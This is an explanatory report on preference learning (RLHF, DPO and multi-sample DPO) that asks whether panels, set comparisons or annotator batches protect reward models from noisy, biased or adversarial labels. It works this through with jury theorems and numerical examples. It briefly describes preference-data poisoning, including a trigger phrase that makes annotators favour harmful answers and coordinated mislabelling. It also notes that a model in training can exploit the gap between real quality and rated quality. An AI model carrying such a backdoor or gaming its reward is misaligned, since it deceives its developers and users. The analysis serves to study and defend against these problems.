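# Does aggregating comparisons over groups protect preference learning from noisy or adversarial annotators?

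## Preference learning from comparisons, and three ways to group them

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers apply it mainly to language models, the programs behind chatbots, after initial training on large amounts of text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that AI models are also far better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at writing a good one.

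Each data point is a comparison, or label, in which one annotator states that one output is better than another. The annotator may be a paid worker, a chatbot user who clicks on one of two replies, or an AI model acting as judge. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since both can be wrong to different degrees. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this, but its reward model was still given only a binary label showing which answer was preferred.

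### From comparisons to a trained model

The step from comparisons to numbers rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden score r. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this comes to 0.73, so about 73 labels in 100 should favour A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Some disagreement is therefore normal under the Bradley-Terry model, and the 27 labels for B are not evidence of mistakes. But no three scores can reproduce a cycle, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides accompanying Lambert's book, lists such intransitivity among the known problems with human preferences.

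Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. A reward model, often the language model itself with an extra layer that puts out a single number, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all labels, the loss

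$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula. With scores of 2 and 1, each label for A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, and each label for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. The pushes balance when 73 labels in 100 favour A. Now let one label in ten flip at random. A's expected share drops from 73 to 68 in 100, and the best-fitting gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. A still ranks above B; the flips have blurred the scores without reversing them. (A real data set rarely holds a hundred labels on one pair. The network pools what it learns from similar pairs.)

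The last step trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and penalises it for drifting from its starting version. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. This step can also amplify faults in the labels. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a model in training can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

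Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best language model under the drift penalty has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the two models,

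$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref the starting model, β the strength of the penalty, and c(x) a term that depends on the prompt x alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones. DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against the label. That helps when the model is wrong. When the label is wrong, it hands the bad label a large say.

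### How labels go wrong

The mildest errors are independent slips, such as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the left-hand answer but meant the right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one pass and false on the next. Statisticians call such errors random label noise. They have no common direction, and one error doesn't help predict another.

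Other errors depend on how hard the pair is to compare. A shopper who never confuses red paint with blue may do little better than chance at telling two shades of white apart. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a function that assigns each pair a probability that the annotator flips the correct label. If the function is constant, the noise is uniform. In one of their variants, the probability is higher when the two options are more alike. They worked with simulated robots, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) draws the same contrast for text, where complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement.

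An average error rate hides this. If an annotator errs on 2 per cent of easy pairs and 45 per cent of hard ones, and one pair in five is hard, the average is about 11 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the errors fall on the hard pairs. More time does not always make a hard pair easy. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

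Shared bias is an error that many annotators make in the same direction on the same kind of output, without coordinating. Guests at a wine tasting, for example, may all favour the wine in the heavier bottle. In text, length often has this effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length systematically affects human judgements, and that annotators reward answers that agree with their own beliefs. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win over others of similar information quality. It regards many such effects as tendencies of human judgement, which makes them hard to remove when collecting comparisons.

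Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish slips from persistent bias. Averaging reduces disturbances that are independent and centred on a stable preference, but it does not remove a persistent bias in one direction, even when every annotator judges alone. They propose the strain of the work itself as a source of such bias, though this is so far a hypothesis. Suppose the shorter of two answers deserves to score 0.5 higher, but a shared taste for length adds 0.8 to the longer one's score. The longer answer then gets about 57 per cent of the labels, and collecting more labels of the same sort only measures the wrong gap more precisely. A personal bias also persists, but other annotators do not share it, as when one examiner marks harshly all year and her colleagues do not.

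Some annotators deliberately give a label they know is wrong. Similarly, when friends choose a film by adding up scores out of ten, one of them may give every film except his favourite a 1. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model annotators who care how the final system behaves, and who label as if they had different preferences when that moves the system towards the behaviour they want.

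In a coordinated attack, several annotators follow a common plan when labeling. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, give the familiar example of "Google bombing". By 2006, enough people had linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography to make it the top search result. Casper and colleagues describe a counterpart in preference data, where an annotator prefers the harmful answer whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. A lone misreporter responds to incentives, so a rule that rewards honesty might persuade him to report truthfully. For attackers, theorists usually assume nothing about the bad data, and Qiao and Valiant even let the attackers see the honest data first.

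### Three ways to group labels

A panel is a group of n annotators who label the same pair, and their votes are usually reduced to a majority label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on that label with training on every vote. Pipelines in practice are often more complicated. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public data set from NVIDIA, three to five annotators rated each pair. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best, averaged and rounded them, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Because a panel averages over annotators, it can outvote one person's slip or quirk, but not a taste that its members share.

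In a set comparison, an annotator compares two sets of k outputs each and gives one label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, designed a training method around such labels because some qualities show only in sets. For example, a model asked for a picture of a software engineer can reasonably draw a man or a woman, but drawing ten men in a row is a problem. The method scores a set by averaging over its outputs, so the quirks of any single output count for less. But it doesn't average over annotators. One annotator still decides each label, and a careless or dishonest label affects training on all 2k outputs.

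An annotator batch is the m labels that one annotator has given, treated as a unit. Qiao and Valiant had phone keyboards in mind, where each person types too little to learn from alone, so the learner must combine many people's typing, and some unknown fraction of those people may be hostile. Averaging over one annotator's labels evens out occasional mistakes and makes habits easier to see. For example, someone who picks the answer that mentions a certain brand in 95 pairs out of 100 may never give a label that looks odd by itself, but the pattern is visible across the batch. A developer can use the batch to judge the annotator and discount or drop her labels, but it does not directly improve the label on any one pair.

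This report also uses p and h. An annotator's competence, p, is the probability that she labels a given kind of pair correctly. The hostile share, h, is the fraction of annotators (or of labels, where the text says so) that an adversary controls. Published papers use all these letters differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues use k for the number of annotators. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019), a follow-up to Qiao and Valiant, uses β for the hostile share, while DPO uses it for the strength of the drift penalty.

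| Symbol | Meaning here | Letters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| n | annotators who label one pair | m in Cheng and colleagues |
| k | outputs in each set | k in Wang and colleagues |
| m | labels from one annotator | k in Qiao and Valiant; n in Kleine Buening and colleagues and in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* |
| p | probability of a correct label | in Qiao and Valiant, p is the distribution to be learned |
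| h | hostile share | ε in Qiao and Valiant; β in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* |

### What makes a label correct

The definition of p assumes that a pair has a correct label, and "correct" has at least three meanings. It can refer to a fact about quality, such as that one program runs and the other crashes. It can refer to what a careful judge would say, for instance the system's designers if they had time to read everything. Or it can refer to the average wish of a population. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the third meaning, treating the annotators as representative and aiming for the system with the highest average benefit across them.

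Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, connects these meanings to the role that annotators play. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement, in which case the designers are free to overrule them. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as a representative sample. Their role affects how to count their votes. Suppose a panel of ten splits six to four over whether a joke is offensive. If the annotators stand in for the designers, the four are probably mistaken and a majority label is reasonable. Coyne thinks a majority label is also defensible for objective facts. If the aim is to learn community standards, the split is the result to record, and Coyne would use the percentage in training. If the annotators have authority, he treats majority rule as a starting point that needs further moral argument.

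A majority vote can also choose the option with the lower average benefit. If two annotators prefer A by a margin of 1 and a third prefers B by a margin of 4, A wins the vote even though B is better on average.

Much of the hope placed in panels comes from jury theorems, which show that under suitable conditions a majority is right more often than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that these theorems assume one alternative is correct independently of the vote. Facts about quality meet this condition, but judgements of pure taste may not. A population's preference can meet it if that preference exists before anyone votes. For example, if 60 per cent of people already prefer A, an honest annotator drawn at random agrees with the population's majority with probability p = 0.6. But if "correct" means whatever the panel decides, the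 panel is right by definition and jury theorems do not apply.

The question is whether grouping labels into panels, sets or batches keeps bad labels from changing what the trained model does, and if so, which kinds of bad label. Some researchers expect a vote or an average to cancel errors because the errors point in different directions. Others answer that annotators often err together, and that a majority vote then turns their shared bias into a near-certain label. Still others would judge each annotator on her whole batch, or change the rules so that annotators no longer gain by misreporting. Some statisticians would rather not take a majority at all, because it discards the margin of the vote, which training could use.

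## The case that grouping cancels random errors

The oldest argument for asking several people the same question is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet was thinking of votes in juries and assemblies, but the mathematics applies unchanged to a panel of annotators. Suppose that n annotators label a pair, that n is odd so no vote can tie, and that one of the two answers really is better. The theorem has two premises:

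- Independence: knowing that one annotator labelled the pair correctly tells you nothing about whether another did.
- Competence: every annotator has the same probability p of labelling it correctly, and p is above one half.

If both hold, the probability that the majority label is correct rises with n and approaches 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses the share of heads settles near p, and if p is above one half, heads win. This explains the limit, but not why a panel of three already beats a single annotator. For that, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, add two annotators to an existing panel and work out when they change its verdict. They can do so only if the panel was split by a single vote. If the correct answer was one vote ahead, the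 newcomers overturn it only when both are wrong, which has probability (1−p)². If it was one vote behind, they rescue it only when both are right, which has probability p². Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the gain in accuracy from the two extra votes, where n = 2m + 1 is the size of the panel before they join:

$$\binom{n}{m}\,p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

If each annotator is independently correct with probability p = 0.7, three annotators are all correct with probability 0.343 and exactly two are correct with probability 0.441, so their majority is correct with probability 0.784. Five votes raise this to 0.837 and nine to 0.901, which cuts the error rate from 30% for a single annotator to about 10%. Additional votes help less and less. The first two extra votes add 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven votes to nine adds 2.7.

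| Votes on the pair | p = 0.4 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.575 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.593 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.621 | 0.901 | 0.999 |

Panels must be far larger when annotators are barely better than chance. If each annotator is correct with probability p = 0.55, it takes about 160 votes to match the accuracy of nine votes at p = 0.7, because the number of votes needed is roughly proportional to 1/(p − 0.5)².

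### How much the theorem tolerates

The premise of equal competence is stricter than it needs to be. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, collect results showing that large panels still converge on the truth if the average competence stays above one half by a fixed amount. Unequal panels can even do better. Three annotators with p = 0.7 have a majority accuracy of 0.784, but two perfect annotators and one with p = 0.1 have the same average and are never outvoted by error. (The credit belongs to the two perfect annotators, as Arrhenius and Markström point out, and not to variety as such.)

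Grouping protects better against careless annotators than against adversarial ones. If four members of a panel of five are right 75 per cent of the time and the fifth clicks at random, the majority is correct with probability 0.844. A panel of three members who are each right 75 per cent of the time is equally accurate, so the random clicker does as much harm as losing two reliable members from a panel of five. If the fifth member instead recognises the better answer and always votes against it, the majority is correct only when at least three of the other four are right. This happens with probability 0.738, which makes the panel slightly less accurate than any one of its honest members working alone.

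If a developer wants a single label for each pair, a majority vote is also hard to improve on. Shteingart and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes when the annotators are independent and equally competent and either answer is equally likely to be better. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) compare the majority vote with an ideal rule that uses the annotators' true error rate and the true frequency of each correct label. The two rules agree on every item if all annotators share an error rate lower than the frequency of the rarer label. When software shuffles the order of the two answers, "the first is better" is the correct label half the time, so comparisons meet this condition at any error rate below one half.

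The competence premise fails in a more serious way when p drops below one half. In the formula for two extra votes, the factor (2p−1) turns negative, so each enlargement of the panel makes the majority label worse. With p = 0.4, one annotator is right 40 per cent of the time and nine are right 27 per cent of the time. With p = 0.3, nine annotators are right only 10 per cent of the time. An annotator can be good at her job overall and still fall below one half on a particular kind of pair, for instance when a fluent answer hides an error that the clumsier answer avoids. (If her colleagues fall for it too, they have a shared bias, and their errors are also correlated across pairs.)

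Even when p never drops below one half, averaging error rates over easy and hard pairs makes panels look more accurate than they are. The annotators in the earlier example err on 2 per cent of easy pairs and 45 per cent of hard ones, and one pair in five is hard. Putting their average error rate into Condorcet's formula gives an error rate of about 1 per cent for a panel of five, but the actual rate is 8.1 per cent. The panel hardly ever errs on easy pairs, but it still gets 41 per cent of the hard ones wrong.

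Panels also cost money, and a developer on a fixed budget may have to choose between more annotators and more careful ones. Arrhenius and Markström model this with a voter whose probability of being right starts at 0.5 and rises steadily with study. If the whole budget would raise one person to 0.8, splitting it among three people would raise each to 0.6, and their majority would be right with probability 0.648, well below the single voter's 0.8. This assumes that extra study keeps improving accuracy at the same rate, which Arrhenius and Markström call unrealistic in most situations. If annotators stop noticing anything new after a minute, the money is better spent on more annotators.

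### Comparing sets of outputs

A panel of annotators cannot correct for chance in which outputs it is shown. A strong model sometimes writes a poor answer to a prompt that a weaker model answers well. Ten careful annotators would then all prefer the weaker model's answer, and they would be right about that pair. But if the developer wants to train towards the stronger model's general way of answering, their unanimous label favors the wrong model. The developer can correct for this by looking at more outputs from each model.

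Wang and colleagues built their multi-sample version of DPO, called mDPO, around this kind of comparison. Where DPO uses the reward of a single output, mDPO uses the average over the k outputs of a set, so the loss for one set comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,j}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x)}\right)$$

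where the outputs marked w belong to the preferred set and those marked l to the other. With k = 1 this is the DPO loss. With larger k, every output in the preferred set receives the same upward push on its log-probability, one k-th of the total, whatever its own merits. A dull story in a winning set therefore rises along with the good ones. The method relies on dull stories turning up in losing sets more often than in winning ones, so that over many prompts the undeserved pushes partly cancel.

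Several of their experiments concern qualities that no single output can show. They trained Meta's small language model Llama 3 8B to pick random numbers, with evenly spread sets as the preferred ones. On 80 per cent of test prompts, the mDPO model spread its choices more evenly than the DPO model. For an image generator asked to draw people in various occupations, they measured the chance that two randomly picked images show different genders, which is 0.5 for an even split. It was 0.11 before training, 0.28 after DPO and 0.35 after mDPO with k = 6. In fiction writing, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored stories out of 14, and the average was 10.6 with DPO, 10.7 with sets of three and 11.5 with sets of five. These results are good reasons to compare sets, but they have little to do with bad labels.

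The evidence on bad labels comes from an experiment with two sizes of the same model, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues collected five answers from each model to every prompt in a set of everyday instructions, then labelled all the larger model's answers as preferred without checking them. These labels are right on average but wrong whenever the smaller model gave the better answer. *DCRM* (2025), a study of preference data sets, describes similar labelling outside this experiment, in data where the preferred answer always comes from the model with the higher overall ranking.

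Their argument for larger sets resembles Condorcet's. If one source is better on average, then the total quality of k answers from it is more and more likely to exceed the total of k answers from the other source as k grows, and the probability approaches 1. The law of large numbers does the work again, with draws from a model in place of votes. For a worked example, let the quality of answers from each source follow a bell curve of the same width, with the better source ahead by half a standard deviation on average. The probability that its set really is the better one is then

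$$\Phi\left(0.5\sqrt{k/2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For single answers this comes to 0.64. For sets of three it is 0.73, and for sets of five 0.785. It takes sets of about 13 to reach 0.90. So a default label that is wrong for 36 pairs in 100 is wrong for about 21 or 22 pairs of sets in 100 when each set has five answers.

Wang and colleagues say only that the probability "approximately" increases, and the qualification is necessary because a larger set can lower it. Suppose a source's answer is 1 point better than its rival's nine times out of ten and 8 points worse the tenth time. The source is ahead by 0.1 points on average. It wins a single comparison with probability 0.9, but a comparison of sets of five with probability only 0.59, because one bad answer outweighs four better ones. The probability eventually approaches 1, but only for sets much larger than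 anyone would read.

### What the 70B and 8B experiment found

With the default labels, the mDPO models beat the model trained with ordinary DPO on the same data, as judged by GPT-4o, and their win rate mostly rose as the set size k went from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel a fifth of the data for k = 1, 2 and 3, and treated its labels as noise-free. With these labels, larger sets no longer helped, apart from a slight edge for k = 2. Models trained on the default labels did considerably worse than models trained on GPT-4o's, but the difference narrowed as the sets grew. Wang and colleagues conclude that set comparison is more robust to label noise, and that single comparisons are best when there is no noise.

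The finding covers a narrower range of errors than the term "label noise" suggests. A default label is wrong only when the draw happens to favour the weaker source, and a larger draw corrects that error. GPT-4o removed most of it by reading the answers, which any human annotator would also do. No person labelled anything in this experiment, so it did not test errors from annotators who are tired, misunderstand a prompt, prefer longer answers or deliberately mislabel. GPT-4o also judged the main comparisons, so a model trained on its labels would have had an advantage in any comparison it scored.

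The experiment dates from 2024. Two later studies test the training method on newer models, but neither repeats the test with noisy labels. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training on groups of answers, one of which has the same form as mDPO. A reward model scored each candidate answer individually. For each prompt, the top-scoring answers became the preferred set and the bottom-scoring ones the rejected set, with eight answers per set for the two smaller models and four for the largest. The baseline was ordinary DPO on one pair per prompt, either drawn at random from the two sets or made up of the best and worst answers. The reported scores are averages over tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

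| Model trained | DPO, random pair | DPO, best against worst | Averaged sets, as in mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.8 | 31.7 | 32.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that groups consistently beat single pairs, but their results for the mDPO form are less consistent. It beats a random pair on two of three models. Against the best-and-worst pair, it scores 0.7 and 0.3 points higher on the smaller models and 0.9 lower on the largest. Part of the apparent benefit of larger groups comes from tuning. With β fixed at 15, OLMo 3 7B scores about 43 with single answers, 45.3 with sets of two, 49.8 with sets of four and 51.2 with sets of eight. But single answers do better with a weaker drift penalty, and when each method uses its best setting, the gain over a random pair is 2.7 points. Another variant, which compares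 every preferred answer with every rejected one and averages the losses, scored 59.6 on the largest model, so training on groups may well be worthwhile even if averaging before comparing is not the best method.

The averaged form was also fragile without a loss term that Leng and colleagues normally include to reward the model for keeping the preferred answers probable. When they left this term out for OLMo 3 7B, with β at 2, the average score fell to 2.1 by the end of training, compared with 39.0 for the untrained model.

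Li and Song (2025), in *Expectation Preference Optimization*, sort a model's answers to mathematics and commonsense questions into a correct and an incorrect group. Their method beat ordinary DPO in every combination of model and data set they tried. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 13B scored 54.7 per cent with groups and 48.5 per cent with DPO, which left it slightly worse than before preference training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping, because Li and Song also shorten the answers and give more weight to those with a higher probability under the starting model. A check with another model found that 3.5 to 6 per cent of the answers labelled correct were wrong, depending on how many answers they sampled, but they did not vary this rate to test whether label noise harms grouped training less than DPO. They also write that they have found no proper way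 to apply the method to alignment tasks, where an answer is not simply right or wrong. Developers depend most on annotators' preferences in those tasks.

### When the annotator misreads the set

The figures of 0.64, 0.73 and 0.785 assume an annotator who always recognises the better set, but real annotators make mistakes. If she is a little too kind to one answer and too harsh on the next, larger sets average out these separate errors along with the chance variation in answer quality, but they don't remove errors about the whole comparison, such as misunderstanding the prompt or clicking the wrong column. If errors of this second kind favour neither set on average and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to her impression of the gap between the sets, she picks the better source with probability 0.63 for single answers, 0.70 for sets of three and 0.73 for sets of five. Larger sets cannot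 raise this probability above 0.84. A panel could help, since other annotators would misread the same sets in different ways. If her errors lean in one direction, larger sets can even make her label wrong more often.

People do seem to misread whole sets when they judge them. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for quality and for diversity. One of the three models wrote poor stories, with an average quality of 1.8 out of 5, and the raters also scored its diversity lower, relative to the other models, than the automatic measure did. The paper suggests that people hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. For *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the instructions themselves mixed quality with diversity. People compared two columns of three responses, and the form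 told them that if one column was too poor to judge, they should choose the other as more diverse.

Set comparison does not protect against an annotator who lies, because one false label reverses the sign of the whole difference inside the mDPO loss. Larger sets also make a simple form of sabotage more effective. In the worked example, an annotator who always votes for the weaker source is right by accident on about 36 per cent of single pairs, but on only about 21 per cent of pairs of five-item sets.

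A set label also takes more reading than a pair label. At k = 5, the annotator reads ten answers to produce one label, but she could instead sort them into five pairs and label each pair. If she reads without error, the majority of her five labels identifies the better source with probability 0.75, compared with 0.785 for the set label. The set label does better because it reflects how far apart the answers are, while each pair label records only which answer she preferred. To gain those 3 or 4 percentage points, the developer gives up four labels, which could have come from four other prompts.

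## The case that grouping strengthens errors annotators share

A panel helps only when its members make different mistakes. Annotators' mistakes may not be independent, even though annotators usually work alone and never learn who else labelled the pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who have no influence on each other can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence all of them.

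### Why annotators who never meet err together

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Suppose the defendant is innocent and the first juror votes "innocent". Her vote is slight evidence that the sun was shining, which makes it a little more likely that the second juror voted "innocent" too. The sunshine is a common cause of both votes, even though the jurors never spoke.

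Annotators' errors have many causes in common. Annotators read the same two answers under the same guidelines, and many learned at school that long, tidy essays get better marks. Their errors are therefore usually positively correlated. If one annotator labels a pair correctly, the pair is probably not misleading, so the next annotator is more likely to be right too.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". If Condorcet's independence premise held, those ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh. But the votes are a sign that the evidence is badly misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too.

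According to Dietrich and List, Condorcet's conclusion can hold if each new juror brings a separate item of evidence. In most courtrooms, though, the jurors all review the same evidence, so a larger jury only gets closer to the verdict an ideal reader of that evidence would give. That reader may also be wrong if, for example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

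Annotators who label chatbot answers normally all see the same evidence, as jurors in a trial do. If an answer quotes an invented but plausible statistic, nothing on the page shows that it is false, and the hundredth annotator has no more evidence than the first. Annotators who look for their own evidence, for instance by running the code or checking a source, can each add new information.

### Independent or competent, but rarely both

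Suppose that 80 per cent of pairs are straightforward, and an annotator labels them correctly with probability p = 0.8. The other 20 per cent are misleading, perhaps because a confident answer contains an error, and on these p = 0.3. In the earlier example, by contrast, annotators labelled most of the hard pairs correctly. Within each kind of pair, annotators err independently.

Over all pairs, an annotator is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which satisfies Condorcet's premise that each voter is right more often than not. But the votes are not independent. A second annotator is right with probability 0.76 if the first labelled the pair correctly, but only 0.57 if the first was wrong. Votes are independent within each kind of pair, but the competence premise then fails on misleading pairs, where an annotator is right with probability 0.3.

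The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the premises of independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if one holds fixed many, ideally all, of the circumstances that voters share, but competence is plausible only if one holds few of them fixed. This is because people who are usually right are still usually wrong in some particular circumstances. Dietrich argued in 2008 that the two premises are therefore almost never justified together.

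He and Spiekermann later proved a jury theorem that avoids the problem. It keeps independence within each set of circumstances and replaces competence with a weaker premise, a tendency to competence. For any amount, the probability of a correct vote must exceed one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short of one half by the same amount. So p = 0.6 must be at least as common as p = 0.4, and p = 0.9 at least as common as p = 0.1. Under these premises larger panels are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches

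$$P(\text{circumstances favour the truth}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{circumstances are neutral})$$

A large panel's majority vote is almost certain to be right on pairs where annotators tend to favour the correct answer, and almost certain to be wrong on pairs that mislead most of them. On neutral pairs each vote is a coin toss, so the majority is right half the time whatever the panel's size. If 70 per cent of pairs favour the correct answer, 10 per cent are neutral and 20 per cent mislead, the majority's accuracy approaches 75 per cent as the panel grows.

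In the example with p = 0.8 and p = 0.3, no pairs are neutral, so the limit is 0.80.

| Votes on the pair | Straightforward pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs | Share of wrong labels that fall on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.760 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.786 | 78% |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.804 | 92% |
| 13 | 0.993 | 0.062 | 0.807 | 97% |
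| Very many | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 100% |

Going from one vote to nine raises overall accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.80, but on misleading pairs, which are one in five, it lowers accuracy from 0.30 to about 0.10. A developer who checks only overall accuracy has no reason to suspect this drop.

Accuracy peaks at 13 votes and then gradually falls to 0.80. The theorem would rule out this decline if its premises held, but they fail here because p is 0.3 on a fifth of pairs and 0.7 on none. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that larger crowds can do worse even when most problems are easy, if competence on the easy problems is not the same distance from one half as competence on the hard ones.

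The nine-vote panel removes about nine-tenths of the wrong labels on straightforward pairs but adds more than a quarter to those on misleading pairs. If every wrong label is equally harmful, the panel reduces total harm. It increases total harm once a wrong label on a misleading pair does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as one on a straightforward pair.

Keeping only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees does not get rid of the problem. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider panels of AI models, including those that developers use as judges. A panel that is unanimously wrong looks the same as one that is unanimously right. If K judges are independent and each is right with probability p, a unanimous verdict is correct with probability

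$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{K}}$$

If nine judges err independently and each is right with probability 0.7, about one in 2,000 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. In the example with misleading pairs, each judge has the same overall accuracy, but about one in 14 unanimous verdicts is wrong, almost all of them on misleading pairs. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent judges would split. If the panel splits less, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, its members' errors are probably correlated.

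### How a reward model learns a shared error

With nine votes per pair, about 20 per cent of the majority labels in the example are wrong. Almost all of these errors fall on misleading pairs, where the worse answer gets 90 per cent of the majority labels, so a reward model that fits those labels well ranks the worse answer higher. If the same errors were scattered at random, they would make the scores less distinct without reversing any ranking, like the random flips described earlier.

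The network reduces its loss by finding features of the text that predict the labels. No feature predicts a random slip, so the network can fit one only by memorising that pair. But if annotators regularly fall for a confident tone, tone predicts thousands of labels, and the network can make all of them more probable by scoring the confident answers in those pairs higher. It learns this shared error in the same way it learns a real preference.

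Grouping strengthens a shared error only if the network can distinguish misleading pairs from straightforward ones. If it can't, it pools them, the better answer gets about 80 per cent of the pooled labels, and the shared error does no more damage than random noise. But a language model easily detects the features that sway annotators, such as length and tone.

On misleading pairs, 70 per cent of single votes favour the worse answer, so a reward model trained on single votes would also rank the two answers wrongly. Panels of nine widen the gap in score between them, because the majority favours the worse answer 90 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 70 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.85 in favour of the worse answer, and a share of 90 per cent to a gap of 2.2. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write either answer, and that β, the strength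 of the drift penalty, is 1. After training, it writes the worse answer 70 per cent of the time with single votes and 90 per cent with panels of nine. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, the figures are 84 and 99 per cent.

Overall label accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the trained model's behaviour. Misleading pairs make up a fifth of the data because of how the developer collected it, but the share of confident errors in what the language model later writes can differ. If those errors earn high scores, training pushes the model towards making more of them.

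### How much correlation a panel can stand

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) describes a model in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. For annotators, the leader might be a worked example in the guidelines, or a label that an AI model suggests before they choose. Each annotator copies the leader with probability c and otherwise judges independently, in which case she is correct with probability p.

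When the leader is right, each vote is correct with probability c + (1−c)p, which is above one half whenever p is. When the leader is wrong, a vote is correct only if the annotator does not copy and also judges correctly. That has probability (1−c)p. A large panel overrules the leader's mistake if this exceeds one half, which means

$$c < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

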